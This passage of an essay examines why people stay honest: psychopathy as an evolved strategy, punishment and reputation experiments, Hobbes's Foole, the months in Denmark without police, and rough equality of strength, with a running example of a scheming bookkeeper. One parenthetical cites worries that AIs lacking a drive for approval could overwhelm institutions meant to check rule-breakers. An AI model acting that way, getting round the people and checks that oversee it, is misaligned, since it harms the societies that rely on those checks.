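Suppose that an honest person earns 4 points a year, while a cheat earns 10 from dealings with people who are off guard and nothing from people who are on guard. Suppose also that the share of people on guard is twenty times the share of cheats. When 1% of people are cheats, 20% are on guard, and a cheat earns 8 points on average. Cheats have more children than honest people and become more common. When 5% are cheats, everybody is on guard and a cheat earns nothing. The share of cheats settles at 3%, where 60%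 of people are on guard and cheats and honest people both earn 4 points.

Robert Frank's argument about visible honesty leads to a similar balance. Mealey distinguished two kinds of sociopath. *Primary* sociopaths inherit a lack of social emotion, and she expected them to make up a small, fairly constant share of every society. *Secondary* sociopaths have a milder inherited tendency and turn to cheating when they have little hope of getting ahead honestly, so their share should vary with social conditions. Her distinction fits the twin results rather well, because shared surroundings mattered only for antisocial children who were not especially callous. Sanz-García and colleagues also found no significant difference in prevalence between countries, but their studies came only from North America, Europe and Australia.

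One objection is that psychopathy doesn't look like a separate strategy. If people vary by degrees in callousness, and many genes each have a small effect, there is no distinct type for selection to keep at 3%. John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1990) made a related point about personality in general. Sexual reproduction would break up any complex strategy that only a few people inherited, because such a strategy needs many genes that work together and reproduction shuffles them in every generation. A single genetic switch could avoid this problem, but nobody has found one for psychopathy. Mealey's defenders can reply that selection might keep a range of callousness in a population, just as it might keep a distinct type.

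Psychopathy might also persist without any benefit, because new harmful mutations arise in every generation and selection takes time to remove them. Pullman and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation with data on handedness, because disturbed brain development makes people more likely to be left-handed or ambidextrous. They combined 16 studies and found that people with high psychopathy scores were not, in general, more likely to be either. This is some evidence against the view that psychopathy is a disorder of early development, but it does not show that psychopathy gave people an advantage.

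The more serious gap is that Mealey's theory requires psychopaths to have left as many children as other people did in the societies where humans evolved. Being rare may not have protected them there, because a cheat in a band of fifty has no strangers to move on to. The anthropologist Jane Murphy (1976) reported that Yupik speakers in Alaska had a word, *kunlangeta*, for a man who repeatedly lies, steals and takes advantage of women while the other men are away hunting. She asked what people used to do about such a man and was told that somebody would have pushed him off the ice when nobody else was looking.

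### Brain damage in infancy

Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999) described two people who had lost part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, before they were 16 months old. A vehicle had run over one, and surgeons had removed a tumour from the other. Both grew up in stable homes with educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally, which partly controls for upbringing. Neither had seriously impaired general intelligence.

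Both stole, lied constantly and ignored punishment. As young adults, each had a child and did not care for it properly, and neither seemed to feel guilt. When the researchers gave them moral dilemmas, they reasoned mostly about how to stay out of trouble, much as young children do. People who suffer similar damage as adults often behave badly too, but they can usually still explain what is right and wrong. Those injured as infants may have needed the damaged region to learn this.

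Neither was a successful schemer. Anderson and colleagues noted that the pair's misdeeds and attempts at a cover-up were impulsive and childishly easy to see through. The two also did badly at a gambling task in which players have to give up some large immediate wins to come out ahead. The damage seems to have affected their foresight as well as their conscience, so these cases cannot show what a person with only one of these problems would do.

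Two cases are very few, and they may not be typical, because doctors are more likely to refer patients whose behaviour causes trouble. In 2004 Eslinger, Flaherty-Craig and Benton could find only ten cases of early prefrontal damage to review. Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) later tested a small group of people whose damage dated from childhood or adolescence. This group approved of selfish rule-breaking in imaginary situations more often than people whose damage occurred in adulthood. We can reasonably conclude that conscience depends on this part of the brain, but not that early damage reliably removes it.

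### Autistic adults and an observer

People who give to charity may care about those the money will help, or about how the gift looks. To separate these motives, Izuma, Matsumoto and colleagues (2011), in *Insensitivity to social reputation in autism*, had the same people choose whether to donate real money both alone and in front of an observer. A gift made alone cannot impress anyone, so it must come from concern for the recipients or some other private motive. If a person gives more when watched, the increase is a sign of concern for reputation.

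Adults without autism gave more when an observer was present, but autistic adults did not. Both groups did better on a test of attention when watched, which suggests that the autistic adults had noticed the observer and that being watched affected them in other ways. According to NEJM Clinician, the groups contained only 10 autistic adults and 11 others, so a couple of unusual people could have changed the result.

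A somewhat larger experiment supported it. *Reputation management* (2013) reports that 19 autistic adults again gave no more to charity when watched. But when the observer was also the recipient and could later give money back, they gave more, though the increase was smaller than among the 20 non-autistic adults. The autistic adults apparently could think about reputation and did so when they had an obvious reason to. *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum* reports a different pattern in children. An observer made no difference to non-autistic children's generosity to an anonymous player, but autistic children gave less when watched.

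These findings give no reason to think that autistic people are ruthless. A ruthless consequentialist would donate only in public, and only when the gain in reputation was worth the money. The autistic adults' donations did not depend on whether anyone was watching, so they resembled Hume's knave less than the comparison group did. Hu and colleagues (2021) offered people money on the condition that a bad cause would also benefit, and autistic participants turned down more of these offers than others did.

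The two motives are not fully separate, however. *Reduced social preferences in autism* reports that autistic adults gave less than others to charities that help people, relative to what they gave to charities for animals, the environment or mental health. They also responded less to the pictures and descriptions of those in need. Their concern for others may depend on different cues rather than being absent.

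These experiments are also a weak test of Approval Reward, because the observer was neither a friend nor someone the participants admired. They do count against the idea that people behave well only to impress whoever is watching, because people whose generosity was unaffected by an observer still gave something.

### What a master schemer would need

A bookkeeper with no sympathy and no wish for approval would still need patience and foresight to carry out a long fraud. Suppose that 2% of people are callous enough to attempt one, and that 10% can keep up a deception for years. If the two traits were unrelated, one person in 500 would have both, and a firm of thirty would have about a 6% chance of employing such a person. The real figure is probably lower, because callousness often comes with impulsiveness. Many callous people can't manage a long scheme, so limited planning explains more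 of their behavior than it does of ordinary people's, most of whom wouldn't want to scheme even if they could.

Even the rare person with both has to work among other people, and a schemer needs their goodwill more than most people do. The disliked bosses in the leadership studies and the man on the ice had lost it. Lack of guilt will not help the bookkeeper produce a storage contract if the owner's suspicious colleague asks to see it.

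## Punishment, reputation and exclusion

If the bookkeeper can't produce the storage contract, she may lose much more than her job. The owner can sue her, other firms will hear what she did, and some of her friends will stop calling. These losses raise L, and colleagues who watch for fraud lower p. Such restraints work even on someone with no scruples, so they might seem enough to keep a whole town of ruthless consequentialists honest.

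### Hobbes's answer to the Foole

The classic argument for external restraint is in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). His Foole accepts that people make agreements and call it injustice to break them. But he asks why a man should keep an agreement when he would gain by breaking it, especially if doing so would give him enough power to ignore other men's insults and strength. *The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head* (2010) points out that the Foole borrows Hobbes's own principle of self-interest, so Hobbes has to show that breaking agreements is bad for the person who breaks them.

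Hobbes first says that a reckless gamble is unreasonable even if it happens to pay off. He then argues that nobody can survive without allies where there is no government to protect them. A man who shows that he thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can join or stay in a confederacy only if the other members misjudge him. He can't count on that, and if they throw him out, "he perisheth". Hobbes argues similarly against seizing a throne, because the attempt will probably fail and, if it succeeds, will teach others to try the same thing.

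The argument is stronger when many people have to make the mistake. Suppose each of the bookkeeper's 29 colleagues has a 5% chance of noticing something wrong in a given year. If those chances are independent, there is about a 23% chance that all 29 miss it in one year, and about a 5% chance that they all miss it two years in a row.

But Hobbes's cheat "declareth" that he thinks cheating reasonable, whereas Hume's knave would keep that view to himself. Kinch Hoekstra argued in *Hobbes and the Foole* (1997) that Hobbes was mainly answering a Foole who is open about his views. Against a secret cheat, Hobbes can say only that secrecy is unreliable, and sometimes it is reliable enough. The bookkeeper, for example, checks the bank statements herself, so she can reasonably count on the owner's mistake.

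Hobbes considered an internal restraint, the pride a person takes in not needing to break their word, but he thought it too rare to rely on and recommended fear instead. The lost-wallet results suggest that he was too pessimistic about people's motives, at least where small sums are involved.

### What other people can do to a cheat

People can make a cheat worse off in several ways, which differ in who has to act and what it costs them.

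| Response | Who acts | What it costs them | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct retaliation | The victim | Time, money or the risk of a fight | Who did it |
| Loss of reputation | Anyone who might deal with the cheat later | Often nothing | The cheat's record |
| Exclusion | The group together | Whatever the cheat used to contribute | Enough to agree on a culprit |
| Third-party punishment | Someone the cheat did not harm | As much as retaliation costs a victim | Who did it, and that it broke a rule |

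The owner retaliates when he sues the bookkeeper. A firm that rejects her application because of what it has heard is responding to her reputation. If the local accountants' association expels her, that is exclusion. A junior clerk who risks his job to testify against her is a third-party punisher.

Third-party punishment is the most puzzling kind, because the punisher has no loss to recover. It may also be distinctively human. In *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance*, Gonzalez-Cabrera (2022) notes that great apes punish others, apparently out of spite, but that evidence of them punishing on another's behalf is hard to find.

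### When reputation is enough

The repeated prisoner's dilemma rewards cooperation because the same two people meet again. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) asked in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* whether reputation could also reward cooperation among people who never meet twice.

In their simplest model, one person can help another by giving up c points, and the other gains b. *Discriminators* help people who helped somebody the last time they had the chance, and refuse people who didn't. *Defectors* never help. A discriminator knows the record of only a fraction q of the people she meets, and gives the rest the benefit of the doubt. Cooperation can last only if

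q > c/b.

To see why, suppose that nearly everyone in a large hospital is a discriminator, and that nurses who will never work together again can cover for one another. As before, a nurse loses 2 points by covering a shift and gains 5 by being covered. A nurse who always covers gets 5 − 2 = 3 points from covering once and being covered once. A defector never covers, and only nurses who don't know her record cover for her, so she averages 5(1 − q) points, where q is the chance that a colleague knows her record. If q is 60%, she gets 2 points and would do better to cooperate. If q is 20%, she gets 4 and does better by defecting. Cooperating and defecting give the same score when q is 0.4, or 2/5.

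The game also has to last long enough for bad reputations to form. Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). For the nurses, that means more than 5 rounds at q = 0.6, but more than 17 at q = 0.45.

Reputation works less well in large groups. In one set of simulations where about ten bystanders saw each act, cooperative strategies made up an average of 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Gossip can spread a reputation beyond the people who saw what happened, and Nowak and Sigmund suggest that language made cooperation based on reputation much easier.

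A well-known weakness of their model is that a discriminator who refuses to help a defector damages her own record, so she has little reason to discriminate. In the simulations, people who helped everybody could gradually replace the discriminators, and defectors then took advantage of those helpers. One solution is to treat a refusal as justified when the person denied help had a bad record. Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect reciprocity, image scoring, and moral hazard*, found that even the simple kind of reputation, which counts every refusal against the person refusing, can keep defectors out if people's social networks change over time.

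A schemer can also manipulate reputations. When the bookkeeper plants an error on the colleague who suspects her, she uses the firm's concern for good records against an honest person. If nobody learns of her false invoices, q for those acts is zero, and she has no reputational reason to stop.

### Paying to punish strangers

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) tested whether people would punish strangers when they had nothing to gain from it. In *Altruistic punishment in humans*, 240 students in groups of four played a common-pot game like the one in the time-pressure experiments. Each student had 20 tokens, worth real money, and each token put in the pot paid every group member 0.4 tokens.

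If all four give everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one keeps his 20, he ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. In half the rounds, students could see what the others had given and then spend tokens to punish them, with each token spent taking three from another member. If the three contributors spend five tokens between them, the free-rider loses 15 and finishes with 29, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing.

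The researchers changed the groups every round so that nobody met the same person twice. A punished free-rider might give more next time, but only to other people. A ruthless consequentialist would therefore never punish, and since everyone could predict this, the threat of punishment would make no difference.

Contributions declined when students could not punish one another, and by the last round about three quarters of them gave 5 tokens or fewer. When punishment was allowed, contributions rose, and more than three quarters of the students gave 15 or more in the last round. About 84% of the students punished somebody at least once, and most of the punishment came from above-average contributors and fell on below-average ones. Students said that free-riders made them angry, and Fehr and Gächter concluded that anger was the immediate motive for punishing.

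They called this punishment altruistic. Elster (2005) points out that the word certainly fits the punishment's consequences, since later partners benefit at the punisher's expense, but may not fit the punisher's motives. Someone who punishes because they enjoy revenge would do later partners as much good as someone who punishes to help them.

Whatever the motive, the experiment shows a problem with the town of ruthless consequentialists. The free-rider faces a large L only because other people are willing to lose money to punish him, so what looks to him like external restraint depends on his neighbours' motives.

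### Punishing the people who cooperate

Those motives don't always favour cooperation. In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, from Boston to Riyadh. This time groups stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without, but students could not tell who had punished them. The table gives average contributions, out of 20 tokens, in eight of the cities.

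| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in all 16 cities punished free-riders, and the cities differed only modestly in how harshly they did so. They differed much more in *antisocial punishment*, the punishment of people who contributed as much as the punisher or more. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities students punished generous members about as heavily as stingy ones. Students contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment. In five of the cities, the chance to punish did not reliably increase cooperation.

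Revenge probably explains much of the punishment of cooperators. Students who had lost tokens to punishment in one round were more likely to punish cooperators in the next, presumably because they guessed that cooperators had punished them. Herrmann and colleagues mention other possible motives, including a desire for dominance and resentment of people whose generosity makes others look bad.

Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where more people thought that tax evasion or fare-dodging could be justified, and where the rule of law was weaker. A comparison of 16 groups of students can't show that weak courts cause antisocial punishment. But it is evidence against the idea that private punishment simply takes over where the law is weak, because people seem to police one another best where the courts already work.

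Punishment can enforce almost any behaviour that enough people want. If half the employees at a firm were padding their expenses, they might make life very unpleasant for a bookkeeper who refused to join in.

### Is costly punishment common outside the laboratory?

The philosopher Francesco Guala accepted that people punish in these games but doubted that this is how real communities sustain cooperation. In *Reciprocity: Weak or Strong?* (2012), he reviewed anthropological and historical research and found no good evidence that small egalitarian societies rely on individuals who punish others even when doing so leaves them worse off. People there gossip, mock offenders, avoid them or move away, none of which leaves them much worse off. When a group does use violence, its members usually agree to it beforehand, and sometimes the offender's own relatives carry it out to prevent a feud. Larger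 communities appoint and pay officials to punish.

Punishment was unusually easy in the laboratory. An anonymous student could take three tokens from someone by pressing a key, and the victim could not confront him afterwards. The students could not talk, refuse to play with a free-rider or leave the group, so they had no cheaper way to show disapproval.

Defenders of the experiments can reply that people rarely have to carry out a threat that works. A village where nobody has beaten a thief for ten years may be honest because everybody knows what would happen to a thief. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim that punishment keeps people honest hard to test, since both sides then expect to see little punishment.

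Better evidence comes from the Turkana, East African herders who raid other groups for cattle. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd (2011) found that raiding parties often included several hundred men, many of whom were neither relatives nor close acquaintances. Men who deserted or showed cowardice could be beaten or fined, even though the Turkana had no central government. These punishments are serious and happen outside a laboratory, but they also fit Guala's view that people avoid punishing alone, because the community decides on them and the offender's age-mates carry them out together.

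### Bands that hold down a bully

Hunter-gatherers seem to live much as Hobbes's argument suggests they should. In *Moral Origins* (2012), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm retells a story that Colin Turnbull recorded among the Mbuti of the Congo forest. The Mbuti hunt by stretching nets in a long arc and driving animals into them. A man named Cephu secretly set up his net in front of the others and caught the first animals driven towards them. That evening the camp ridiculed him, and a young man refused to give up his seat for Cephu. When Cephu argued that he was an important man and deserved a better place, another hunter told him to go and be chief of his own band elsewhere. Cephu's group of a few families was too small to hunt well with nets on its own. He apologised, and the others took all his meat.

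Nobody hit Cephu, and each person who mocked him risked very little. But L was enormous for him, because he could hardly live without the people he had cheated.

Among apes such as chimpanzees, strong males dominate weaker ones. Boehm thinks that some human foragers also want to dominate, but that the rest of the band forms an alliance against them, which he called a *reverse dominance hierarchy*. The band starts with jokes and criticism, then ignores the would-be ruler's orders, and may finally expel or kill him. Richard Lee, who lived with the !Kung of the Kalahari, heard how a community had killed a man called /Twi, who had himself killed several people. They ambushed him in daylight, and the men shot him with poisoned arrows. After he died, the women joined the men in stabbing his body with spears, so that everyone shared responsibility.

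Boehm's evidence comes from recent foragers, whose ancestors may have lived differently. Anthropologists also tend to record memorable killings and overlook bullies who got their way for years. Still, similar accounts come from several continents, including that of the Yupik man whose neighbours might have pushed him off the ice.

### Did executions change human nature?

In *The Goodness Paradox* (2019), the primatologist Richard Wrangham proposed that such killings gradually changed human temperament. He distinguishes *reactive* aggression, a hot-tempered response to a threat or insult, from *proactive* aggression, which is planned. People show much less reactive aggression than chimpanzees but are very capable of planned violence. Wrangham thinks that once people had language good enough for plotting, weaker men could agree to kill a violent bully, and that over thousands of generations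 these executions removed many of the most hot-tempered men, while milder men left more descendants.

Even rare executions could lower average aggressiveness over many generations. Suppose that each generation killed the most aggressive 1% of men before they had children, and that aggressiveness was 40% heritable. The average would fall by about 0.005 standard deviations per generation, or one standard deviation in under 5,000 years. In reality the process would be slower, because many victims would already be fathers and groups would sometimes kill the wrong man.

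Wrangham supports the idea by comparing people to domesticated animals. When Russian researchers bred foxes for tameness, some also developed floppy ears and white patches, and Wrangham sees similar side effects in the smaller faces and lighter build of modern humans. Lord and colleagues (2020) weakened the comparison by reporting that the foxes came from Canadian fur farms where breeders had already selected for unusual coats and friendliness, so tameness may not have caused the other changes. Researchers also don't know how often ancient people executed one another.

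Even if Wrangham is right, selection by execution could have made people calmer without making them any less inclined to scheme. Executions would have removed men who lost their tempers in public. They would have done much less to remove a patient, outwardly friendly man who planned in secret, and the executions themselves required secret planning. For this selection to explain honesty, the executioners would also have had to catch thieves and liars reliably.

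### Who punishes the people who don't punish?

People can benefit from punishment without helping to punish. Suppose a village stays honest because some villagers confront thieves. A villager who never steals but avoids confronting thieves gets the same safety with less effort and risk. If people like him do better, they will become more common until nobody confronts thieves. The others could punish him for shirking, but then somebody has to punish those who don't punish shirkers, and so on without end.

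Loss of reputation largely avoids this regress, because people who refuse to help a cheat save the time and resources that helping would take. Violent punishment is still subject to it, since a lone punisher may get hurt.

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) offered a solution in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*. In earlier models, punishers acted without coordinating, and each lost the same amount however many took part. In the 2010 model, people first signal that they are willing to punish, at a small loss to themselves. They punish only if enough others have signalled too, and each punisher loses less when more people take part.

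Suppose that a man who confronts a thief alone can expect to lose 12 points, while four people who do it together lose 1 point each, and that every villager gains 3 points from the honesty that follows. Nobody has a reason to act alone. But if three people are ready and a fourth is needed, the fourth gains 3 − 1 = 2 points by joining. If four are ready, a fifth does better to stay at home. The village therefore settles on a lasting mixture of people who punish and people who leave it to them, with enough punishers to confront thieves.

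This model fits the field evidence well, since it predicts that people will talk first and then act together, as they did with /Twi. It also makes punishment possible without much goodwill, because a punisher whose help is needed gains by helping. However, the model assumes that people who signal will later act. A ruthless consequentialist would signal and then leave the punishing to the others if he thought they could manage without him.

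### Taking sides in other people's quarrels

Most theories of morality try to explain why people behave well. DeScioli and Kurzban (2009) argued in *Mysteries of morality* that these theories overlook half of morality, because people also judge others over matters that don't affect them. They call the part of the mind that guides a person's own behaviour *conscience* and the part that judges other people *condemnation*. The two solve different problems, so they probably rely on different mechanisms.

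DeScioli and Kurzban then suggest that condemnation came first, and that conscience is partly a defence against it, because a person who can predict what others will condemn can avoid doing it. This would explain why conscience often depends so little on consequences. In one study, 90% of people said it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to save five others. If conscience existed only to make people do good, it should approve of pushing him, since four more people would live. A conscience that exists to keep people out of trouble should instead forbid whatever their neighbours would punish.

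That does not explain why the neighbours condemn anything. The two researchers proposed an answer in *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (2013). When two people fight, bystanders often have to take sides. If they all support their own friends, a village of forty may split into two groups of twenty and have a long and bloody fight. If they all support the stronger person, the fight ends quickly, but they create a tyrant. A third option is to side against whoever did something that everyone recognises as wrong. Then nearly all forty end up on the same side, the fight is short, and no one person always wins. On this view, moral condemnation evolved so that bystanders could choose the same side.

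The theory can explain rules that seem to help nobody, such as food taboos, because people can use any rule to choose sides as long as everyone knows it and can tell who broke it. It less easily explains why societies everywhere condemn theft and unprovoked violence. Perhaps people more readily agree on rules that protect them, in which case the benefits of good behaviour do help explain which rules they adopt.

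The theory could also supply an ultimate explanation for Approval Reward. If forty people might unite against anyone who broke a rule, feeling bad at the thought of their disapproval would have been very useful. As with strangers who may turn out to be neighbours, a false alarm would have done less harm than a missed threat, so a bookkeeper might have this feeling even when she could steal without risk.

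### Seven months without police

On 19 September 1944, the German forces occupying Denmark arrested much of the Danish police and deported about 2,000 officers to concentration camps. Until the liberation the following May, the country had no regular police, only improvised, unarmed watchmen who could do little unless they caught a criminal in the act. The lawyer Jørgen Trolle described this period in *Syv Maaneder uden Politi* ("Seven Months Without Police", 1945), and the Norwegian criminologist Johannes Andenæs later made the case well known.

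Copenhagen recorded about ten robberies in all of 1939. Wartime conditions had raised the number to about ten a month by 1943. After the arrests, robberies rose to more than a hundred a month, and thefts reported to insurance companies increased at least tenfold. Courts imposed much heavier sentences on the few thieves who came before them, but this did not make up for the lower chance of arrest.

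Fraud and embezzlement do not seem to have risen noticeably. Andenæs's explanation was that once an embezzlement is discovered, people usually know who did it. A mugger relies on his victim not knowing him, so without police he can walk away, but an embezzler's employer knows her name and address and can still dismiss her, sue her and warn other firms. Most of L, the loss she faces if caught, therefore never depended on the police.

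The figures are rough, and the worsening war brought shortages and sabotage that might have increased theft even with the police in place. Victims may also have had more reason to report a crime to an insurer than to an absent police force, and frauds take longer to discover than robberies. Even so, such a large and sudden rise in robbery is hard to explain without the loss of the police.

The same figures show that most people did not turn to crime. Copenhagen and its suburbs had roughly a million inhabitants, so a thousand robberies during those months, each by a different person, would have involved one inhabitant in a thousand. Theft involved more people, but most Danes evidently did not need police to stop them from robbing their neighbours. Police seem to matter most for a small minority and for crimes by strangers. The Danish tax audits found a similar gap between checked and unchecked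 income, but it extended well beyond a tiny minority.

### Do institutions need people who want to follow rules?

Byrnes thinks that punishment explains much less than it appears to, because somebody has to do the punishing. In *6 reasons*, he asks readers to imagine designing a society in which anyone might be a thief or a traitor. A burglar alarm would be useless if its installer worked with burglars. Soldiers could use their weapons to set their own taxes to zero, and vote counters could sell the result, so every guard would need another guard. Byrnes believes that no country has ever had rules that could survive these conditions, and that nobody knows how to write them.

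He thinks real countries manage because something like 99% of people are *intrinsically* motivated to follow and enforce norms. They take pride in keeping the rules, don't constantly look for exceptions, and will go to some trouble to expose people who break them. The honest majority can then find most of the others and remove them from positions of trust. He adds that foreign powers have often given corrupt countries well-designed constitutions without reducing their corruption.

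A small calculation shows how much the honest share matters. Suppose that a fraud in the tax office can succeed only if three officials, chosen independently, all agree to ignore it. If 1% of officials are willing, that happens once in a million attempts. If half of them are, it happens one time in eight. The rules are the same in both offices. (This is also why Byrnes worries about a future with many AIs that lack Approval Reward, since he doubts that existing institutions would hold against them.)

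People who put incentives first can accept all of this and still ask where the 99% came from. If Boehm and Wrangham are right, generations of expulsion and execution helped to produce people who care what others think. Parents, schools and employers keep rewarding honesty during a person's life, and the motive might fade if they stopped. On this view, Byrnes has described how the motive works but not what produced it or what maintains it.

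Gächter and Schulz (2016) found some support for this in *Intrinsic honesty and the prevalence of rule violations across societies*. They ran a private die-roll experiment with about 2,500 young people in 23 countries. People claimed more in countries with more corruption, tax evasion and political fraud. The participants' dishonesty could not have caused the corruption, because the corruption data were for 2003, when they were too young to have contributed to it. But parents may have passed on the same habits that made the institutions corrupt. Even in the most corrupt countries, most people lied much less than they could have.

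New York City effectively tested both views. Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could ignore parking fines because of their immunity. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, counted more than 150,000 unpaid tickets over five years. Diplomats from Kuwait averaged about 250 each, while those from Norway and Sweden had none. In general, diplomats from more corrupt countries ran up more tickets. Then the city gained the power to take away offenders' diplomatic number plates, and unpaid violations fell by about 98%.

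The Norwegians parked legally even though they faced no fines, which is hard to explain by present incentives alone. They had presumably brought a habit or a conviction from home. Yet the threat of losing their plates was enough to change the behaviour of nearly all the diplomats who had been breaking the rules. Gonzalez-Cabrera suggests measuring how far people hold a norm for its own sake by how little their compliance depends on outside rewards. By that measure, some of these diplomats held the norm very firmly and others hardly at all, so an average across them would describe neither group.

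The dispute is partly between two kinds of explanation that can both be right, since selection and upbringing may have created the motives that institutions now depend on. The two sides disagree about how long those motives would last if nobody rewarded or punished anyone. Byrnes's theory implies that an inborn drive would survive but would attach to whatever people then admired. If honesty is mainly a habit that incentives maintain, it should slowly disappear without them. Seven months in Denmark and five years in New York are too short to settle this, because the people involved had grown up under ordinary enforcement.

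Present punishment cannot directly explain why someone stays honest when nobody is watching, because L then has no effect. Some people may wrongly fear being caught, but participants in private die rolls had little reason to. Past punishment may still explain a great deal, by having helped create the h that remains. Punishment also requires people strong enough to carry it out. The Foole's best case was a man who gains so much power by cheating that nobody can punish him, and a confederacy can threaten him only while he still needs it.

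## Rough equality of strength

Another explanation of human restraint is that people are roughly equal in strength and cunning. The bookkeeper has to worry about the owner because he is about as clever as she is, can hire a lawyer, and would have most of the firm on his side. Nearly everybody is in her position, since people differ too little for one of them to rob, deceive and discard the rest for long. Even someone without scruples therefore usually does better by getting along with others.

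### Hobbes's equals and Hume's helpless creatures

Hobbes begins his account of life without government with the rough equality of human strength. He accepts that some people are plainly stronger or quicker than others, but argues that even "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by plotting in secret or by joining with others who face the same danger. He thinks minds are even more equal than bodies, because prudence comes from experience and everyone gains experience at the same rate. He supports this by noting that almost everyone is satisfied with their own share of wisdom, which he considers the usual sign of an equal division.

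That proof reads like a joke, and people's reasoning ability varies more than he allowed. But the explanation works even if minds are unequal, as long as the bookkeeper can't count on fooling everyone around her. A suspicious colleague can ask to see a storage contract without being as clever as the person who would have to forge it.

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume argued that rules of justice, such as respect for property, are useful only where goods are somewhat scarce and people are somewhat generous. Nobody would bother to own things if everything people wanted were as plentiful as air, or if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves, as he thought people in some families nearly do. The rules also stop being useful at the other extreme. The survivors of a shipwreck grab whatever will keep them afloat, and a decent man who falls among ruffians has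 to seize the nearest sword, whoever owns it.

Hume then added a condition about strength. He imagined rational creatures who lived among human beings but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people ought to treat these creatures gently out of humanity, but that justice would not restrain them. The creatures could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever people wanted, and only compassion would limit what people took.

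He was describing what people would owe such creatures, so his argument explains behaviour only if people mostly keep the rules they find useful and drop the others. On that assumption, people of roughly equal strength protect one another by making schemes not worth attempting. They can notice a scheme and resist it, which lowers p and G in the sum from the first section. They can also join forces against the schemer, which lowers p further and raises L.

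### One strong man and six villagers

Suppose a man with a strength of 3 wants to take land from villagers who each have a strength of 1, and each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of the total strength. The table uses the gain of 100 and the loss of 300 from the first section, and leaves out scruples.

| Attacker | Defenders | Attacker's chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
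| Strength 3 | One villager | 75% | 0 |
| Strength 3 | Two villagers | 60% | −60 |
| Strength 3 | Six villagers | 33% | −167 |
| Strength 60 | Six villagers | 91% | +64 |
| Strength 60 | Twenty villagers | 75% | 0 |

The man is three times as strong as any villager, but he cannot profitably attack even two who stand together. An attacker as strong as sixty villagers can profitably rob six of them, and twenty would have to resist to reduce his expected profit to zero. In practice he would probably do better, because L depends on somebody being able to make him suffer. If L falls from 300 to 30, it takes 200 villagers to reduce his expected profit to zero.

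The villagers' numbers protect them only if enough of them turn up. Suppose four of the six are enough to drive the weaker attacker off, and each decides independently whether to come. If each has a 90% chance of coming, at least four will come 98% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, that falls to 34%. Nobody wants to face the man alone, so a villager who doubts the others is more likely to stay at home, which gives the others more reason for doubt. A bully can therefore win without getting stronger, by keeping his victims from talking to one another or by picking a separate quarrel with each.

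He can also recruit some of the villagers. If four of the six join him, his side has a strength of 7 against 2 and wins 78% of the time. The attack then has an expected profit of 11 before he pays his followers. The larger side has this advantage whether or not it is the decent one, so a majority can rob a minority in the same way.

### Weapons as levellers

Weapons make Hobbes's premise more plausible. A man's size helps him a great deal in a wrestling match but does little to protect him from an arrow, and many more people can shoot at him at once than can get hold of him. The men who killed /Twi with poisoned arrows did not have to be stronger than he was. If weapons left the man in the example with no advantage over any one villager, his chance against all six would fall from 33% to 14%.

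If people have lived with such weapons for long enough, this levelling may have shaped their morals as well as their behaviour. Drawing on Boehm's work, Cofnas (2020), in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, argues that coalitions of the majority have controlled human bands since at least the early Middle Palaeolithic, which began roughly 300,000 years ago. In his account, these coalitions deliberately imposed norms that served the common good, and over time this enforcement favoured people disposed to acquire such values. If he is right, a balance of strength helped produce an inherited disposition to acquire them. Cofnas also says that all evolutionary explanations of moral beliefs, including his own, are speculative accounts of how things could have happened.

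He thinks a society's norms depend largely on the balance of power between its factions. Norms that frustrate many people's impulses are less stable, because people are more likely to resist them. A band in which nobody can dominate should therefore end up with rules that most members can tolerate. If a small group gained control of the weapons, the same process could produce rules that suited only that group.

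Weapons make people in a society roughly equal in strength only when most people can get them. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry sailed into Tokyo Bay with steam-powered warships that Japan could not match, and the United States then forced Japan to open to trade. Within 15 years Japan was remaking its government and industry, which was one way to restore the balance of power.

### Equals may strike first

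Hobbes himself thought that equality led to conflict. He argued that people who are equally able have equal hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want the same thing become enemies, whereas someone obviously weaker would give way. Each rival also knows that the other might attack, so the safest course is to attack first.

Suppose that two equally strong farmers each have land worth 10. A farmer who attacks by surprise wins nine times out of ten, and the winner takes both farms. Attacking first is therefore worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 on average. Waiting is worth 10 if the neighbour stays at home, but only 0.1 × 20 = 2 if he attacks. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning and can expect 10. Attacking is better whatever the neighbour does, so two ruthless farmers will fight even though they would prefer to be left alone.

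Now suppose that each farmer has friends who would avenge him, and that an attacker who wins has only a 10% chance of surviving them. A surprise attack is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.8, and a farmer whose neighbour stays at home does much better by staying at home too. The farmers are as equal as before, but now other people of similar strength will take part. Equality between two people gives them little protection unless others are willing to step in, and the previous section showed how much that willingness can depend on people's motives.

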